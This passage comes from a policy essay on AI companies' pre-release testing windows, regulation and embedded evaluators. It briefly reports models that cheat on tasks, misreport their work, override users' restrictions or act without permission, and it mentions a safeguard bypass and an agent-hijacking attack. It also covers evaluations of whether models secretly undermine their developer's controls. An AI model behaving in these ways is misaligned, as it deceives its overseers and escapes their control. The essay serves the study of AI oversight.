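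Developers may also test less because each new model differs less from the last. OpenAI said in the same framework that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. Suppose that in the one-firm example, these smaller changes cut the chance of a serious fault from 10% to 5%. The firm then tests for 2.5 weeks instead of 5.3 and misses the fault 53% of the time instead of 27%. Its chance of releasing a faulty model stays at 2.7%, because the lower chance of a fault exactly offsets the weaker test. But if the firm releases twice as many models, it will release twice as many faulty ones over a year.

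OpenAI's recent releases don't fit the explanation that testing periods are short mainly because each new model is a smaller step. SecureBio had only days to test GPT-6 Astra, which was a large advance in cybersecurity. It had much longer to test GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed within three months and improved little on some biology tests.

A firm may also overestimate how safe its new model is. Suppose the real chance of a fault is still 10% but the firm thinks it is 5%. It will test for the same 2.5 weeks, but its chance of releasing a faulty model will be 5.3%. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) lists overconfident founders as one reason AI companies may take too little care. He also discusses firms that could not pay for all the harm they might cause, and so have less reason to prevent the worst of it. Both problems can arise without competition. Trout works for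 a company that insures AI, so he has some interest in finding problems that insurance could solve, though he says his employer did not fund the research.

A shortage of testers would limit testing even if developers were in no hurry. For example, METR's work on the DeepSeek and Qwen models was brief even though they were already public. But a shortage cannot explain why a tester who is ready to start gets access only days before release. Race pressure may also cause a shortage inside a company, if managers move staff and computers from testing to new products. The mortgage lender New Century similarly reduced its capacity to check its loans when it cut its auditors' budget.

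Competition could even lengthen testing if customers reward safety. The firm in the example would test for 8.1 weeks instead of 5.3 if a fault would drive away enough customers to double its loss from 300 to 600. The risk of losing customers may have influenced OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, since few businesses want a model that misreports its work or acts without permission.

But customers can reward only what they notice and care about. Many users liked the version of GPT-4o that flattered them, at least at first. When a model helps someone make a weapon, most of the victims are not the developer's customers. Trout argues that markets discipline firms reasonably well for accidents that hurt their customers, but much less for catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Competition may therefore improve tests for dishonesty and broken code while weakening tests for biological misuse. That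 would resemble the mortgage market, where competition seemed to weaken checks mainly on borrowers whose creditworthiness was hard to judge.

Competition has probably shortened some testing windows. The theory and the study of protein scientists both suggest this, developers say that delay is expensive, and OpenAI compressed its GPT-4o evaluations into a week to meet a launch date. But nobody has measured how much testing time AI companies give up because of rivals. The harm that falls on outsiders may well matter more than competition, and it would remain even without rivals.

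### Data that could separate the causes

Each explanation predicts something different about when testing is short or weak.

| Main cause | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Race pressure | Windows shorten when a rival is about to release and lengthen when the rival is delayed |
| Harm that falls on outsiders | Tests for such harm are weak even when no rival is close |
| Automation | Windows shorten, but users find no more faults after release |
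| Smaller steps between models | Windows are shortest for the models that change least |
| Overconfidence | Developers expect fewer faults than later appear, with or without a close rival |
| Too few testers | Testers turn down access or leave some of the offered days unused |
| Customers who reward safety | More competition goes with better tests for faults that customers notice |

To check these predictions, researchers would need to know when the final checkpoint of each release was ready, how many days each tester was offered and used, and how much the model had changed since the previous release. They would also need to count the serious faults found afterwards, adjusting for how many people used the model and how hard outsiders looked for faults. The planned release date would be especially useful. If a company had scheduled four weeks of testing and cut it to two just after a rival's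 announcement, race pressure would be the most likely explanation.

The best comparisons would come from events that delay a rival but reveal nothing about the developer's own model, such as a power failure at the rival's data centre. Anthropic's pause in November 2026 is less suitable. It may have eased the pressure on OpenAI while SecureBio was testing GPT-6.2 Astra, but SecureBio's access had begun in October, before the pause. The summer's incidents had also given OpenAI its own reasons for caution, so the longer testing window could have come from either that caution or the reduced pressure.

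Even with good records, researchers might need years to get a clear answer. Suppose testing windows have a standard deviation of eight days, and a close rival shortens them by five days on average. Researchers would need about 40 releases with a close rival and 40 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The study that traced who carried out AI evaluations drew on only 75 system cards across all developers. Internal schedules could provide an answer sooner, because they would show how a company changed its plans for a single model when a rival acted.

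## Can rules or agreements protect testing before release?

A rule that made every developer test for some minimum period could stop rivals from cutting testing short to release first. It could also make developers test for longer than is profitable, to protect people outside the company. Developers have reason to welcome a minimum just long enough to end the race, but not one long enough to protect outsiders.

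### How a shared minimum works

Suppose two firms like the one in the earlier example are about to release similar products, each with a 10% chance of a $300 million fault. Each week of testing costs a firm $2 million in lost sales. If one firm releases first, it also takes $3 million of business a week from the other until the other releases. Each firm does best to test for 1.6 weeks, whatever its rival does. They release together, so neither takes business from the other, and each has an expected cost of $23.2 million.

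If both firms had to test for 5.3 weeks, the expected cost would fall to $18.6 million each, because they would catch more faults and still release together. But if only one firm tested that long, its expected cost would be $29.6 million.

Such a rule needs enforcement, because a firm that tested for only 1.6 weeks while its rival complied would save about $6.3 million. If a regulator catches one violation in four, the fine has to exceed about $25 million to make violations unprofitable. Release dates are public, but a regulator may struggle to tell how much testing a firm did beforehand, or on which version.

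If a missed fault would also do $3 billion of harm to outsiders, the firms ought to test for about 14.9 weeks. Each firm's expected cost would then be $30.5 million, more than it loses by racing. The firms might agree among themselves to test for 5.3 weeks, but it would probably take a law to make them test for 14.9.

Competitors the rule doesn't cover can also undo it, because customers who won't wait can switch to them. In April 2026, for example, the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek released models that anyone can download. R&D World (2026) notes that such cheap models fall below the level of hacking ability at which the newest US policy applies. A rule can safely leave out companies whose products are much weaker, since few customers will switch, but it will need to cover those companies once they catch up.

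A mandatory wait also helps only if developers use the time. A firm could finish its tests in 1.6 weeks and leave the model on a server until the minimum had passed. Waiting can have benefits other than testing. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, only to selected partners, and R&D World reports that roughly 50 of them used it to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws. Such partners can repair their systems before attackers get a similar model.

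### Who tests, and who can say no

Governments have adopted several arrangements that bear on testing, but none gives an outside tester a routine veto over release.

| Arrangement | Who tests | For how long | Which version | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer and, with exceptions, external evaluators | At least 20 business days in most cases | Includes the version with the fewest safeguards | The developer; the European Commission can act under the AI Act |
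| US order of 2 June 2026 | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days | A model not yet released to other trusted partners | The developer |
| Agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The center | No general minimum | Early versions and released products | The developer |
| California and New York laws | The developer, which reports any outside testing | No minimum | The model due for release | The developer; the state can enforce the reporting duties |

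The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to a shared minimum. It offers developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to meet their duties under the AI Act. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, testers need enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. SecureBio and Apollo Research had less time than that with OpenAI's recent models. But the Code gives the 20 days only as an example, so a developer can argue that a familiar test needs less.

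The Code also says testers should have suitable access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and that developers should test the safeguards themselves against attack. The passage on time doesn't say how many of the 20 days must come after the final checkpoint. A developer could therefore use most of them on an early version and only a few on the model it releases.

Developers who sign the Code must normally bring in external evaluators. They are exempt if an early search finds nobody qualified, or if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. To qualify as similarly safe, a model must score no higher on quick tests of ability, apart from minor differences, and have no known change that could materially raise the risk. The second exemption saves work on small updates but, as with near-final checkpoints, models with similar scores can still differ in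 rare faults.

Before releasing a model, a developer must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. The developer itself judges whether those risks are acceptable. The European Commission, which runs the AI Office, can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model that breaks the law, but that power helps only if the Commission can spot the problem. The experts who led the drafting of the relevant chapter of the code warned that the office's staff constantly faced urgent deadlines, and supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people.

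The American order is weaker on paper. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed by President Trump on 2 June, told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, developers could give the government a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still be taking part. The framework covers only models whose hacking ability passes a threshold set by the director of the National Security Agency. The order also rules out using the framework to create a mandatory licence or approval process.

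An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). R&D World cites a median gap of 49 days between a leading developer's major releases in the first months of 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. At that pace, a 90-day review would often have left a developer with two models under review at once, and even a full 30 days would take up about three-fifths of the typical gap. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reports that the White House decided in August not to publish its AI framework, which makes it harder for outsiders to know what developers have agreed to.

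Some federal testing predates the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. CAISI's team found two new security flaws and at first thought attackers could not use them. It then combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. Finding the attack took persistence as well as early access, which is a good reason for evaluators to keep working after release.

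State laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a report before releasing a frontier model. The report must cover the model's catastrophic risks, the developer's evaluations and the involvement of outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act has the same requirements and takes effect at the start of 2027, according to the blog post *Beware delaying public deployment*. These reports could embarrass a developer that had barely tested its model, but neither law sets a minimum testing period or lets an auditor delay a release.

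States can also sue. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If courts make developers pay for harm to outsiders, developers will have more reason to test even without a fixed minimum, though a lawsuit may take years.

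A mandatory evaluation would not necessarily close these gaps. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The institute therefore argues that the rule would have force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The deadline protects developers from indefinite delay, but if CAISI is understaffed, a developer could legally release a model that nobody outside the company has properly tested.

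### The government holds back two models

Ten days after an order that ruled out mandatory approval, the US government used a different power, export controls, to force a model off the market. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It had also given selected partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for cyber defence. Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. After learning of this, the government imposed controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

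Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after its suspension.

This may not have removed much danger. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. The new filter also blocks more harmless programming requests. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but other researchers could check its claim about the older models fairly easily.

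The episode may have had more effect on later releases. According to the law firm Steptoe, Anthropic agreed to look for its own security flaws, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. It also promised designated agencies earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, along with help from its staff. Developers now know that a safeguard failure can take a product off the market for weeks, which gives them a commercial reason to look harder for such failures before release.

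The government intervened at an earlier stage with GPT-5.6, asking OpenAI to stagger the release, reportedly over concerns about hacking. On 26 June, OpenAI gave the new models only to a small group of trusted partners. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that OpenAI did not want such a process to become the long-term default. Both companies asked for a more predictable system.

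The government acted against two leading rivals within two weeks, which may have reduced what each could gain from the other's delay. But it was looking mainly at hacking, and a review of one danger can use up time before release without addressing another. METR had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way, and OpenAI later released the model widely despite its tendency to override users' restrictions.

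### Evaluators inside OpenAI

External evaluators mostly get their access, and sometimes their business, from the companies they assess. A rating agency was in much the same position when a bank could take its next deal to a competitor. Even the EU Code lets the developer choose the evaluator.

After the Hugging Face break-in, developers promised to give outside evaluators more access. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company with an employee's access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, which Zvi describes in detail.

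| Organisation | Subject | Length | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with a team of six | Only agreed models, periods and questions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | No publication of results on internal-only models |
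| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not stated | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its answers. METR can choose what to look for within the agreed run, but it had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour. Goodfire's independence is also open to question. Zvi cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work.

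Apollo's terms on publication are mixed. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, including evidence for their conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Readers will still know of some gaps in the evidence, because Apollo can explain how the cuts affect what readers can judge and can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

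Apollo's access to people is narrower. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. OpenAI can also withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and said that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If evaluators can speak only to approved employees, they may never speak to someone who knows about a problem.

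OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired, was not persuaded. He had been the company's technical contact for two outside groups investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and he called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon. OpenAI had fired two other safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders. Whether or not the firings were justified, they could discourage other employees from speaking freely to evaluators.

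The dispute soon spread to the evaluators. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was not giving the access it had promised and had interpreted the whole assessment as covering only part of one model's training. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, accused Meinke of misrepresenting access that was only initial. Chen said the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

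Neither man publicly named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right. But the scope matters because Apollo has to check, among other claims, the claim that models have not tried to undermine OpenAI's controls during internal use. Records from part of one training run could provide little evidence about that. Nightingale expects Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

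These agreements are still much better than a few days with a nearly finished model. However, no evaluator can stop a release, and Zvi objects that none is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Transluce's planned work in 2027 comes closest, since it will include information on how test results affect release decisions.

### A fixed wait before internal use

Most of these rules focus on release, but by then a developer may have been using the model for weeks or months. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

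*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that longer waits before release can make things worse. The worst danger it considers is a company using a misaligned model to build a more powerful successor that inherits the problem. Keeping the first model from the public does not prevent this, and it leaves society less aware of what AI can do and outside safety researchers with weaker models to study. The post recommends against delaying public release unless the developer also slows development and internal use.

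That conclusion depends on which danger is greater. Public release can help criminals, and it lets rivals use the new model in their own AI research. The author accepts both points and is far from confident that the benefits of release outweigh these harms. If a model could help many people make biological weapons, withholding it from the public may be sensible even if staff continue to use it.

A fixed wait before internal use would address the gap more directly. Staff might have to wait 30 days after the developer finishes a model before using it for ordinary work, and only testers would have access until then. METR has asked for tests before widespread internal use, but a developer in a hurry can shorten a test. With a fixed wait, shortening the tests would not let staff start any sooner.

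How much research a developer would lose by waiting depends on how much the new model would help. A 30-day wait loses the equivalent of three days' work at the old pace if the new model makes researchers 10% more productive than the old one does, and 30 days' work if it doubles their productivity. Developers would therefore lose little by following the rule while models help only a little, but they would be more tempted to break it as models took over more of the research.

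A wait could also delay the discovery of faults that appear only in everyday work, such as the unreleased OpenAI model's tendency to work around its restrictions. Limited use by monitored staff during the wait could reveal some of these faults. The wait would not protect the model from theft.

The hardest problem may be deciding when the wait begins. If every new checkpoint restarts the wait, a developer that keeps improving its model may never be allowed to use the latest version. If small changes don't restart it, the developer could start the wait with an early version and change that version substantially before the 30 days are up. Outsiders would also find it hard to check compliance, because internal use is much less visible than a public launch. Embedded evaluators could check the company's usage records, but only if their agreements covered internal use.

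### What changed for loans and ratings after 2008

American financial regulators faced similar problems after the mortgage crisis and made disclosure one of their main remedies. Since 2011, the issuer of a publicly registered security backed by loans has had to review the loans, disclose which ones broke the stated lending rules, and say who decided to include them. Under these rules, banks could not have kept their waivers from investors in such securities. But the rules do not apply to private sales, which have since become the usual route for new mortgage securities without government backing.

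A later rule, in force since 2015, also covers many private sales. It requires the issuer or underwriter of a rated security of this kind to publish the findings of any outside loan review at least five business days before the first sale. Regulators did much less to change how rating agencies get business. Congress told them to study a system that would assign agencies to deals, but the issuer generally still chooses the agency and pays for the rating.

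It is hard to tell how much these rules improved the loans themselves, because subprime securitization had almost disappeared by the time they took effect, and lenders also came under a separate duty to check that borrowers could repay. The rules did give investors information that Clayton's clients had kept to themselves. A similar rule for AI could require developers to publish outside evaluators' findings, and any failures the developers had decided to accept, five business days before release. Investors can use those days to turn down a bad security, but people whom a model might harm cannot protect themselves by declining to buy it, so a regulator would still need the power to delay the release.
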